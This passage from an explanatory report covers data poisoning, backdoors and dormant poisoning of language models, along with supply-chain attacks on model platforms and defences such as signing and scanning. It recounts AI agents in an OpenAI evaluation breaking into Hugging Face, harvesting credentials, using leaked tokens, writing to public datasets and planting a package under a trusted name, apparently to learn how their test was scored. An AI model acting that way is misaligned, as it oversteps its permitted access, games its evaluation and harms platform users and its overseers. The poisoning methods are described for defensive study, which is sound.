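The effect appeared in other kinds of data as well:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Without the added clean data | With it |
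|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 outdated bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading script | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 mislabelled images of digits | Misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The result for harmful answers is the most relevant to safety but the least dramatic. The untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time, and the researchers reported each run at its worst point. They kept the total amount of data fixed in that experiment, so the clean examples replaced poisoned ones.

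In these experiments, a developer who screened a contributor's dataset by training a trial model on it alone would have found little or nothing. Training on the full mixture would have produced the backdoor, but tests would have revealed it only if they included the trigger. Developers might prevent this by removing features that mark where data came from, such as names or templates, before mixing it with other data. Deleting the names from the number lists eliminated the German in all nine variants that the researchers tried, but they have not tested this as a defence against an attacker.

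It is unclear how common the effect is. The researchers built the poisoned data themselves, used a light form of fine-tuning on the language models, and did no pretraining. The German backdoor also failed to appear with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. When Souly and colleagues planted gibberish, the amount of clean data made little difference. A related post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Strong data-level defences had little effect on that attack. Clean data can dilute a poison, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, so a developer cannot assume that adding more is safe.

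### Caps on each source

Screening may miss some poisoned examples, so the developer can also limit how much any one source affects training. The training software multiplies each example's loss by a weight, which is normally 1. If a source supplies *n* examples and *n* is larger than the cap *m*, the developer sets the weight of each to *m*/*n*. With a cap of 10, each rating from a user who sent 200 would have a weight of 0.05. This limits the user's influence as much as accepting only ten ratings would, but still uses the information in all 200.

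For backdoors, the cap should be a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the dataset. In a dataset of 10 million documents, a cap of 0.01% allows 1,000, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models write gibberish. The cap should also be applied after any other reweighting. Meta gave each heart reaction roughly a hundred times its natural weight, so a limit on hearts that ignored this would have allowed them roughly a hundred times the intended influence.

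The hardest part of capping each source's influence is deciding what counts as one source. The Pravda network had over 190 sites, so a cap on each site would have allowed the network more than 190 times the intended influence. The same cap would also limit how much text could come from Wikipedia, a single site with millions of useful articles. A developer would probably exempt Wikipedia, and would then have to accept any poisoned text its editors missed. Caps can also reduce the already small amount of data from small language communities, which may have only one newspaper or one active forum.

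### Training methods that expect wrong labels

Some training methods assume that a certain share of preference labels is wrong and try to cancel the effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for DPO. Write ℓ(*y*⁺, *y*⁻) for the standard DPO loss on a pair in which the labeller preferred *y*⁺, and ℓ(*y*⁻, *y*⁺) for the loss if the label were the other way round. If each label has a chance *e* of being flipped, with *e* below one half, the corrected loss is

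[ (1 − *e*) ℓ(*y*⁺, *y*⁻) − *e* ℓ(*y*⁻, *y*⁺) ] / (1 − 2*e*).

For *e* = 0.1 this becomes

1.125 ℓ(*y*⁺, *y*⁻) − 0.125 ℓ(*y*⁻, *y*⁺).

Suppose the model currently gives a 73% chance that people prefer the response that really is better. The standard loss is 0.313 if the label is correct and 1.313 if it is flipped. With one label in ten flipped, the average is

0.9 × 0.313 + 0.1 × 1.313 = 0.413,

which is higher than it would be with clean labels. The corrected loss is 0.188 for a correct label and 1.438 for a flipped one, and its average is

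0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313.

This is exactly the loss with no flipped labels. A single label may still push the model the wrong way, but the errors cancel over many labels.

The developer needs more data when the labels are noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many for *e* = 0.1 and 25 times for *e* = 0.4.

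GPT-2-large, an old and small model, was trained to write favourable film reviews after 40% of the labels had been flipped at random. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels. The gain was smaller with Llama-2-7b on HH-RLHF. With *e* set to 0.1, the corrected loss improved the model's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

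The correction depends on the flips being random. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and 1,000 of them have wrong labels, so *e* = 0.1. If careless users made the mistakes, about 10% of the labels on every subject are wrong, and the correct 90% outweigh them. If one group planted all 1,000 on a single company that nobody else asked about, every label on that subject is wrong, with no correct ones to outweigh them. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so the formula applies the same correction.

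The corrected loss makes the second situation worse. In DPO, each pair pushes on the model with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite preference, which is 0.5 at the start of training. The corrected loss adds *e*/(1 − 2*e*), or 0.125, to every push, so a planted label initially pushes 25% harder than it would under ordinary DPO. As the model learns the planted preference, the ordinary push fades towards zero, but the corrected push never falls below 0.125. This constant push is based on the assumption that some labels will point the other way, and on this subject none do.

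A developer also has to choose *e*. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on data held back from training, but if that data comes from the same endpoint, it may also contain the attacker's votes.

This method discounts the preferences of honest minorities even when there is no attacker. If 10% of users sincerely prefer short answers and the developer sets *e* to 0.1, the formula treats their votes as errors and, on average, cancels them completely. Under ordinary DPO, those votes would have moderated the model's preference for long answers.

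The method corrects only labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with poor text instead. The researchers added responses from an unrefined model to the supervised examples and did not change the preference data. The model they then trained with DPO did noticeably worse than one that had started from good examples.

### Tests before release

A developer who missed the poison in the data may still notice it in the model, but general benchmarks are unlikely to reveal it. Suppose planted content affects one request in 10,000. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has less than a 10% chance of including such a request. If it includes one, the score changes by 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone can easily move it by more than one point. This is why the poisoned models in many of the experiments had normal scores.

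Targeted tests focus on one subject or behaviour. If a developer asks 300 varied questions about a company and finds no planted claim, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such questions produce one. Choosing the subject is difficult, but the collected data can help. An unusual number of new ratings about one company or one type of code is a reason to test it. Williams and colleagues found that tests on the same kinds of conversation as the training data also help.

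Comparing a new model with the previous checkpoint makes small changes easier to see. The developer gives both models the same prompts and looks at where their answers differ most. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the rate at which Zephyr chose the invented-animal claims rose from 5% to 51%. A developer who saw only the second figure might think the model was guessing, but the jump between versions is hard to miss. Meta planned such comparisons for each new version of BlenderBot 3. These comparisons also produce false alarms, because every useful update changes some answers, and people have to decide which changes they wanted.

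None of this reveals a backdoor unless the tests happen to include its trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, survey methods that instead inspect the model's internals, usually with a small set of clean data. Some are designed to detect poisoned models, some to recognise inputs that contain a trigger, and some to remove the backdoor behaviour by retraining the model. The survey does not compare detection rates. Retraining is risky to rely on, since clean post-training removed some of the backdoors described earlier but strengthened another.

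### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer first gives the new model to a small share of users. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% release covers 100,000 of them. If planted content appears in one in 10,000 of those conversations, about ten people a day will see it. Somebody has to recognise it as false and report it, which is unlikely for a plausible claim about an obscure subject. A backdoor may not appear during the trial if nobody uses its trigger.

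Staged release works better for changes that affect everyone, but only if the trial includes a measure independent of the ratings used in training, such as reviews by people who did not provide those ratings. OpenAI did not catch GPT-4o's sycophancy in its trial because the users in it seemed to like the model.

If something goes wrong after release, the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Rollback is the only defence that does not require the developer to understand the attack, but it does require a checkpoint from before the poisoning began. That checkpoint can be hard to identify when the poisoned data entered gradually, or when a company ships several versions a day. Users also lose any improvements made since then.

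Rolling back the model leaves the poisoned records in the pool, so the next training run could bring the behaviour back. Before that run, the developer has to find and remove them, along with any data collected while the poisoned model was in use. If it didn't log where each record came from, it may have to discard everything that arrived in the same period, including honest ratings.

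## How shared model platforms can be compromised

A developer can remove poisoned records from its own training pool, but not from a model that someone else has already trained. Many developers start from such models, which they download from shared model platforms. These are public services where people upload and download models and datasets, and the best known is Hugging Face.

### What people download

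Each model on the platform has a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. The largest files usually contain the weights. Configuration files describe how to assemble the model and how to split text into tokens. Some repositories also include loading code, a program that the user's computer runs to open the model. Datasets have repositories too, some with loading code.

One altered repository can affect many later models because people build on each other's work. Someone might fine-tune a popular model to answer legal questions and upload the result, which somebody else then adapts for Polish contracts. If 50 people build on a model and 20 more build on each of their versions, 1,050 models descend from the original. Most of their developers may never have looked at the original's page. Later training removes planted behaviour from only some of these descendants. Altered datasets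 can also affect many later models, and these include public collections of reasoning traces that can carry planted recommendations.

### Two kinds of harm

Some files contain malware that runs when the file is opened and can steal passwords or take control of the machine. Other files are safe to open but contain poisoned examples or weights, so the harm appears only in how a model behaves. A file format that prevents malware does not protect against this kind of poisoning.

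| Item | Can it run code when someone opens it? | Can it carry poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in Python's pickle format | Yes | Yes |
| Weights in the Safetensors format | No | Yes |
| Dataset stored as plain text | No | Yes |
| Dataset with its own loading code | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration | Only if the program that reads it has a flaw | Not in the weights, but a changed setting can alter how the model reads text |

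Malware on a developer's machine may also be able to poison a model by changing the training data or weights stored there.

### Model files that run code

Pickle is a common format for saving Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and an attacker can add instructions that run other code. The computer runs this code while loading the file, before the user has asked the model anything.

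*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published by the security company JFrog in early 2024, described about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, a popular toolkit whose files often rely on pickle. One of them gave a remote server control of any machine that loaded it. JFrog let a decoy machine connect to the server to see what the attacker would do, but the connection ended after a day, and the attacker had sent no commands.

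The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so the attacker may have been a researcher. JFrog says most code of this kind on the platform comes from researchers or people seeking rewards for finding flaws, and some of it only opens the calculator. JFrog left such harmless demonstrations out of its count of 100, but the count doesn't measure how many uploaders were criminals. Some users reported a dangerous model from an account that JFrog thinks may be connected to the first one, and Hugging Face blocked it.

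At that time Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked suspicious ones as unsafe, but people could still download them. The scanner also missed some. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more malicious models on the platform. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, even a broken pickle file can run harmful code. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and the scanner's developers improved its handling of broken files. Hugging Face has also added JFrog's scanner.

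These repairs have not ended the problem. The security company Rapid7 found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote-access malware. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the platform's trending list before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. The uploader imitated OpenAI's name, which did not require access to its account.

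The known harm in all these cases was to the machines that opened the files. The code could have altered training data or weights on those machines, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Leaked tokens

An attacker who gets into a trusted account can tamper with models people already download, without having to persuade anyone to try an unfamiliar one. Programs log in to Hugging Face with access tokens, which work like passwords. Some tokens only let a program read files, while others also let it change them. Programmers sometimes publish tokens by accident in code they share.

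In 2023 the company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face and found more than 1,500 working access tokens. Hundreds had write permission, including some for the organisations behind the open models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia. Anyone who found one of these organisations' write tokens could have replaced the weights in an official repository, and people would have downloaded the new version from a page they trusted. Lasso Security did not show that anyone had altered a model, and Hugging Face cancelled the tokens.

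TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes a breach of Spaces, the part of Hugging Face's site where people run AI applications. The company suspected that someone had accessed some of the secrets stored there, including tokens. It cancelled some tokens, notified the people affected and recommended tokens with narrower permissions. A leaked token does less damage if it opens only one repository. As with the tokens that Lasso Security found, there is public evidence of access but not of altered models.

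### Abandoned account names

Programs usually find a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. A program written years earlier will then download the new model without warning. Expired web domains create the same weakness in image datasets.

In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the problem by taking over abandoned names and uploading its own models under them. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered models under those names, and when the researchers deployed them there, the replacements ran the researchers' code. Google then began checking for abandoned models every day. Developers can also avoid the problem by having their programs load one exact version of a model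 rather than whatever is now at its address.

The researchers replaced the models, including their weights, but only as a test. Their replacements ran code, which made the swap easy to prove. A replacement with poisoned weights and no malware would have been much harder to notice.

### A conversion service that could be hijacked

Hugging Face developed Safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle. A Safetensors file contains only the model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them. To help people switch, Hugging Face offered a service that opened a PyTorch model, saved its weights in the new format and used an automated account to propose the new file to the model's owner.

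Hugging Face's conversion service had to open a model's old file to convert it to a new format. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious PyTorch model could therefore run code inside the service. That code could obtain the token for the service's automated account and use it to propose changes to other people's models. A proposal containing altered weights would have looked to a model's owner like a routine one from Hugging Face.

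The altered file would have been safe to open, so a service meant to protect people from malware could have helped an attacker spread poisoned weights. The model's owner would still have had to accept the proposed change. HiddenLayer demonstrated the method but did not report that anyone had used it to alter a real model. A service like this can prevent the attack by opening each file in an isolated environment without access to the token.

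### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face also opens datasets automatically, and in July 2026 an intruder exploited this. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder collected credentials there and moved into several internal systems over a weekend, gaining access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for the company's services.

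Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also reported the incident to law enforcement and advised users to replace their own tokens as a precaution.

The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but did not know whose they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own models, which it had been testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation based on the ExploitGym benchmark. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, but had not intended them to attack Hugging Face.

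Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. None of these accounts suggests that the agents were trying to poison models or datasets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who observed that the agent used a mode that only simulates the result whenever it sent a destructive command to the cloud systems. An attacker who wanted to alter models might have used the same access very differently.

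### What the finding of no tampering covers

Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. These findings concern changes to what outsiders download, not whether the intruder read or copied private data.

Hugging Face was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' data. On 27 July it published more findings in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets and some records of searches. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the test. An earlier version, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), stated that the datasets contained solutions, but Hugging Face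 later corrected this to the more cautious wording.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents also obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised change had reached its published software, and it found no sign that the agents had written to its database from the machines it examined. In one case described in a later technical report by OpenAI, the agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed the change, but nobody merged or released it.

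According to the same report, an agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. The agents used some of the exposed credentials during the attack. An attacker with a user's write token can alter that user's models or datasets without breaking into Hugging Face, the risk that Lasso Security identified in 2023.

OpenAI also describes agents putting material into public datasets on the platform, mainly to store it or pass it to one another. In one case an agent "repurposed" an existing public dataset for this, and OpenAI doesn't say who owned it. Because the agents did write to the public part of the site, the finding of no tampering is better understood to mean that they did not corrupt models or datasets that other people use.

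The finding is only as reliable as the records behind it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mostly from the agents' own logs, and compared them with records from its systems. The platform also keeps a history of changes to each repository, so an ordinary edit to a public model should have left a trace. These records make the finding fairly convincing for public files. But it covers only this intrusion, not any poisoned models or datasets that people may have uploaded earlier.

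The agents replaced a trusted package used in testing at OpenAI by getting an internal software store to keep their own package under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the replacement. If one had, it would have run the agents' code while appearing to use the trusted package.

### Weights that turn harmful after fine-tuning

An attacker can also upload a poisoned model from their own account, without stealing a token or exploiting a flaw. In dormant poisoning, the attacker prepares weights that behave well when users test them but turn harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, this attack needs no trigger in the input.

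*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Gloaguen and colleagues published earlier that year. The attacker trains the model to behave safely as it is and, at the same time, to behave harmfully after a small amount of further training. The attacker can't know what data a future user will train on, so they simulate it with ordinary examples.

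A simplified example shows why testing the downloaded model doesn't help. Suppose a model's chance of refusing a dangerous request is σ(*s*), where σ is the logistic function and *s* is a score that depends on the weights. A sound model and a poisoned one both start with *s* = 4, so each refuses 98% of the time. A user then fine-tunes both on the same mathematics problems. In the sound model, *s* drops to 3.5, and the model still refuses 97% of the time. The attacker has arranged the poisoned model's weights so that the same training lowers *s* to −2, and that model now refuses only 12% of the time.

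Lee and colleagues tested this on small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the models answered questions, some acted as agents that used tools such as email, and some worked from pictures of a screen. After ordinary fine-tuning, the highest rate of harmful responses among the question-answering models was 92.5%, and the highest rate of harmful actions among the agents was 93.9%. For example, an agent asked to email a schedule to an assistant might send the user's private information to a stranger.

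Fine-tuning could also activate harmful actions that the researchers had not planted. The researchers could hide several types of harmful behaviour, such as fraud and disinformation, in one agent, and the same fine-tuning activated them together.

An attacker who uploads a poisoned model has much more power than someone who posts comments or rates responses, because they control every weight in the model. Anyone who can train and upload a model has that power, but as with a poisoned dataset, other people have to choose to use it. A leaked token or an abandoned account name could help an attacker get past that obstacle.

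Most of the usual checks miss a poisoned model. A malware scanner doesn't detect the poisoning because the file contains only numbers, and screening the fine-tuning data doesn't help because that data is clean. To find it, the user has to test the model again after fine-tuning, on subjects that may be unrelated to the new training.

### A defence that uses the model's own good behaviour

The attacker has to make the model behave safely at first, or people would notice the poisoning. Lee and colleagues use this initial safe behavior to help the user. Before fine-tuning, the user gives the downloaded model a set of harmful requests and records its responses. The model also rewrites each request as a harmless one on the same subject. For instance, a request to install software from an untrusted link might become a request to open the official download page.

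Before each step of fine-tuning, the software calculates roughly what the step would do to the model. Let *x* be a harmful request, *x*′ its harmless version and *y* the response that the downloaded model gave to *x*, usually a refusal. Write π₀ for the probabilities in the downloaded model and π₁ for those after the previewed step. The software looks at two quantities, given here in simplified form:

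*d* = log[π₀(*y* | *x*) / π₁(*y* | *x*)]

*d*′ = log[π₁(*y* | *x*′) / π₀(*y* | *x*′)].

A positive *d* means the model has become less likely to refuse the harmful request, and a positive *d*′ means it has become more likely to refuse the harmless one. If either is positive, the software adds a penalty to the loss, which pushes training in a safer direction. Otherwise, it leaves the step unchanged.

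Suppose a step would lower the chance of refusing the harmful request from 90% to 60%. Then *d* is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, so the software adds a penalty. If the same step lowers the chance of refusing the harmless request from 2% to 1%, *d*′ is −0.69, and the software adds no penalty for that change.

With this defence, the rate of harmful responses was at most 2.0% in the question-answering models, and the rate of harmful actions was at most 14.2% in the agents. The models remained useful and rarely refused harmless requests. The agents improved a lot, but an agent that takes a harmful action in up to one in seven of these tests is still not safe to leave unsupervised.

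The defence also depends on the user having examples of the right kinds of harmful request. Lee and colleagues took theirs from public safety benchmarks, which cover subjects such as fraud and cybercrime. Those benchmarks are unlikely to cover a dormant preference for one company's products or a habit of writing one particular flaw into code, so the defence might well miss these.

Lee and colleagues poisoned all the models in their experiments themselves. There is no confirmed public case of someone distributing a dormant model through a shared platform, but such a model would pass the tests people normally run before building on it.

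## How shared model platforms and their users reduce the risk

Every protection for shared models has gaps, so anyone worried about both malware and poisoning needs several of them.

| Protection | What it helps to stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors files | Malware in the weights file | Poisoned weights, and malware elsewhere in the repository |
| Malware and pickle scanning | Malicious code of a known kind | New or disguised code, and poisoned weights |
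| Isolated processing of uploads | Uploads that attack the platform itself | Harm to people who download the same file |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Changes made with a leaked token | Changes by someone who controls the account |
| Pinning one version | Later replacement of a model | Anything wrong with the pinned version |
| Signatures | Files altered after signing, or signed by someone else | Poison that was there before signing |
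| Bills of materials | Losing track of which models used a bad dataset | False or missing entries |
| Tests before and after fine-tuning | Harmful behaviour that the tests cover | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |

### Safer files and malware scans

The simplest way to keep malware out of a weights file is to use a format with no place for executable code. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights. A program that opens the file only copies numbers into memory. Hugging Face reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited Safetensors in a joint project with EleutherAI and Stability AI, two developers of open models.

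Since version 2.6, PyTorch has also made its files safer to open by loading only weights and a short list of approved object types unless the user allows more. But many pickle files remain in circulation, and people still open them with older software, so platforms scan them as well.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no label may be clean, but its scan may also be pending or have failed.

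Another scanner lists the outside functions that a pickle file would call, without running them, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and that users remain responsible for checking what they open. The scanner relies on a list of dangerous functions, so it can miss functions that aren't on it. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a security researcher argues that such lists can't keep up as attackers change their methods.

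A scanner can allow only functions known to be safe, instead of blocking those known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents a tool that does this when a program loads a pickle file. This approach blocks new kinds of attack by default, but it also blocks a harmless model that needs an unusual function until somebody reviews it.

Hugging Face also shows results from outside scanners, including one from JFrog. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's scanner was designed to reduce false alarms, because code inside a weights file is not always malicious. Hugging Face also uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program, which its older documentation says does not cover attacks through pickle files. But Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has since added detection for AI model files.

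These scans now cover most of the public site. By 1 April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. In October 2025, VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, announced that its results would appear beside files on Hugging Face (VirusTotal, 2025). The scans cover more than 2.2 million public repositories of models and datasets, according to Hugging Face's own announcement (xcid and bquintero). These figures don't measure how much malware the scans missed.

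### Limiting what an attacker can reach

A platform has to open many uploads itself, for example to preview a dataset or convert a model. The safest way is to open each one in a temporary environment that holds no credentials and has no connection to other systems. Malware in the upload would then control only a machine that has nothing worth stealing and will soon be deleted. The machine that the July 2026 intruder first reached at Hugging Face did hold credentials. Rapid7 points out that datasets and loading scripts look like research material but often behave like programs, and recommends separating the machines that process them and giving those machines few credentials.

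Hugging Face fixed the flaws that led to the intrusion and tightened the rules on what can run on its servers. It also changed its alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face has continued to make smaller changes since then. On 6 November 2026 it released an update to Transformers, its library for loading and running models, that strengthened the isolation of templates, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes*. A template is a small program, often stored with a model, that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects, so a model with safe weights can still come with a template written to attack the computer running it.

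Hugging Face had begun to reduce its reliance on long-lived tokens before the intrusion. Many publishers upload models from automated systems, which used to need a stored token. Since 8 June 2026, these systems have been able to upload without one, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). The system proves its identity each time it runs and receives a temporary token. Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 1.19.0* adds that this token expires after an hour and works only for the repository or account that the publisher names. If a programmer accidentally published the token, it would usually have expired by the time a stranger found it. Someone who took over the automated system could still upload a model.

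The same month, the company introduced accounts for automated work in large organisations. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, administrators can give these accounts access only through tokens limited to what each task needs. A later edition describes sign-in by fingerprint, face or security key instead of a password, and a way to invite outside collaborators to a private repository without giving them access to the rest of the organisation's work.

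The simplest rule for abandoned account names would be to ban anyone from reusing a name under which someone has published a model. GitHub has a narrower rule. When a user renames or deletes an account, GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that many people had recently copied. Hugging Face's documentation lists security features such as access tokens and malware scanning, but it doesn't list a rule on retired names. Users should therefore protect themselves against reused names.

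### Keeping to one exact version

A program that requests a model by name normally gets the newest version. On Hugging Face, each saved version has an identifier that depends on the repository's contents and history. A developer can test one version and then pin the program to it by writing that version's identifier into the code.

If a developer pins a model to the identifying code of a specific version, the program will keep loading the same weights even if someone later uploads altered ones with a stolen token. If someone takes over an abandoned account name, their repository won't contain the pinned version, so the download will fail instead of silently delivering a different model. The developer has to pin the code rather than a label such as "main", because the owner can move a label to different files. Pinning also blocks good updates, so somebody has to check for corrections from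 time to time.

Users can also compare a downloaded file's hash with the one the publisher lists, which catches a file that someone altered on another site or during the download. This check doesn't help if the attacker controls the page that lists the hashes, because they can replace both the file and its hash.

The Transformers library runs a model's own loading code only if the user turns on "trust_remote_code". Leaving it off prevents malware in that code from running, but also rules out some models with unusual designs. A user who needs one of these can read the code first and pin the version so that the code can't change.

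Companies can also download a model once, check it, and keep it in a private store for employees to load. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes a commercial service that works this way and can reject any model that Hugging Face's scan has not marked as safe. This rule still lets through harmful models that the scan misses. The private store also needs protection, since the agents in the July 2026 intrusion put their own package into OpenAI's internal software store under a trusted name.

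### How a signature on a model works

A digital signature lets users detect a replaced file even if the attacker has also replaced its hash. The publisher creates signatures with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to create one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. OpenSSF explains that signing matters particularly for AI because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that puts it to use. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format in which one signature covers all of a model's files, and can cover datasets too. It works as follows:

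1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file.
2. It writes these hashes into a list called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry gives the path to a file and that file's hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user downloads everything and checks the manifest's signature with the public key.
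5. The user's software recalculates the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest.

In symbols, let *h* be the hash function and *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ the files. The manifest *M* lists the path and the hash *h*(*f*ᵢ) of each file, and the signature is

*s* = Sign(private key, *M*).

The user accepts the model only if Verify(public key, *M*, *s*) succeeds and every downloaded file has the hash that *M* gives for it.

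If an attacker changes one weight, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so step 5 fails. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the signature is no longer valid, so step 4 fails. The attacker can't create a new signature in the publisher's name without the publisher's private key, but they can sign the model with their own key. Both steps will then succeed for anyone who uses the attacker's public key.

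Users have to decide in advance whose signature to accept. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 had 244,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face*. It came from the account Open-OSS, which could have produced a valid signature in its own name. Only users who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have noticed anything wrong.

Maruseac and colleagues' format accepts several kinds of key. A company can use its existing system of certificates, which are documents that link a key to a name. A publisher can also create their own certificate, but it is weak evidence of identity to strangers because anyone can make one in any name. The free service Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity through an existing login and issues a certificate for a temporary key, so the publisher has no permanent key that could leak years later. However, anyone who takes over the login can sign as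 the publisher.

Model-signing tools are still new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. The package page for a later version, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classed it as early-stage (alpha) software. Google (2025) described plans to build signing into uploads to model platforms, so that publishers would not need to run a separate tool. Hugging Face already lets people sign repository changes with GPG, an older signing program, but its documentation explains that this guarantees a file's origin, not its safety.

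A valid OpenSSF signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It would expose weights that someone altered with a stolen access token, as long as the thief did not also have the signing key. It does not show that the training data was clean. A publisher who unknowingly trained on a web crawl with 250 planted documents would sign the resulting backdoor along with the rest of the model. Someone who uploads a dormant model can sign it too. Signing a dataset reveals later changes to it, but doesn't show that its contributors were honest.

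### Recording datasets and parent models

A user who wants to know what went into a model needs a bill of materials, which lists the parts of a piece of software. Versions for AI also list datasets and parent models. On the signing project's discussion page, ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* distinguishes this record from a signature, which helps verify a model's origin and integrity, and from a provenance statement, which describes how the publisher built the model.

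All three records can be attestations, which SLSA's *Software attestations* defines as authenticated statements about a piece of software. A plain signature covers only the file, while an attestation can add a claim, for example that a particular program trained the model on a particular dataset. Authentication shows who made the claim, but the user still has to judge whether to believe it.

The main formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX, and Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign, supports both. A CycloneDX entry for a model can include a model card that names its training datasets, and a "pedigree" field that lists the models it came from. SPDX version 3 describes models and datasets as separate packages and links them with labelled relationships. The label "trainedOn" connects a model to a dataset, and "descendantOf" connects it to a parent model.

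Suppose researchers find poison in a public dataset of reasoning traces. A company with complete records can look up every model it trained on that dataset and every model it built from those models. Without such records, the company would have to ask each team which datasets they remember using.

The search works only if every developer in the chain has kept records. In the earlier example, an original model has 50 direct descendants, each with 20 descendants of its own. If one of the 50 developers doesn't name the original as a parent, a search will miss that developer's model and the 20 built on it. Hugging Face has a simpler public record called the model tree. Visitors can use it to list adapted versions of models, and since May 2026 they have also been able to view only original models. The tree depends largely on what uploaders say about their own models.

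A complete bill of materials still wouldn't show whether a dataset was clean. An entry that names a Common Crawl archive from December 2025 identifies the data exactly, but doesn't show whether it contains planted comments. OpenSSF's format doesn't yet have standard fields for training data, though Maruseac and colleagues say work on adding them is under way. Google hopes signed records like these will eventually automate much of the response to a compromise.

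### Testing before and after fine-tuning

Signatures and bills of materials do not show how a model behaves, so users also have to test it, both before and after fine-tuning, in case a poisoned behavior was dormant during the first test.

Lee and colleagues designed their defence against dormant poisoning to preserve the downloaded model's own safe responses during fine-tuning. The table shows how often each poisoned model gave harmful responses or took harmful actions, with and without the defence. The figures for agents are averages across two benchmarks.

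| Model | Task | As downloaded | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
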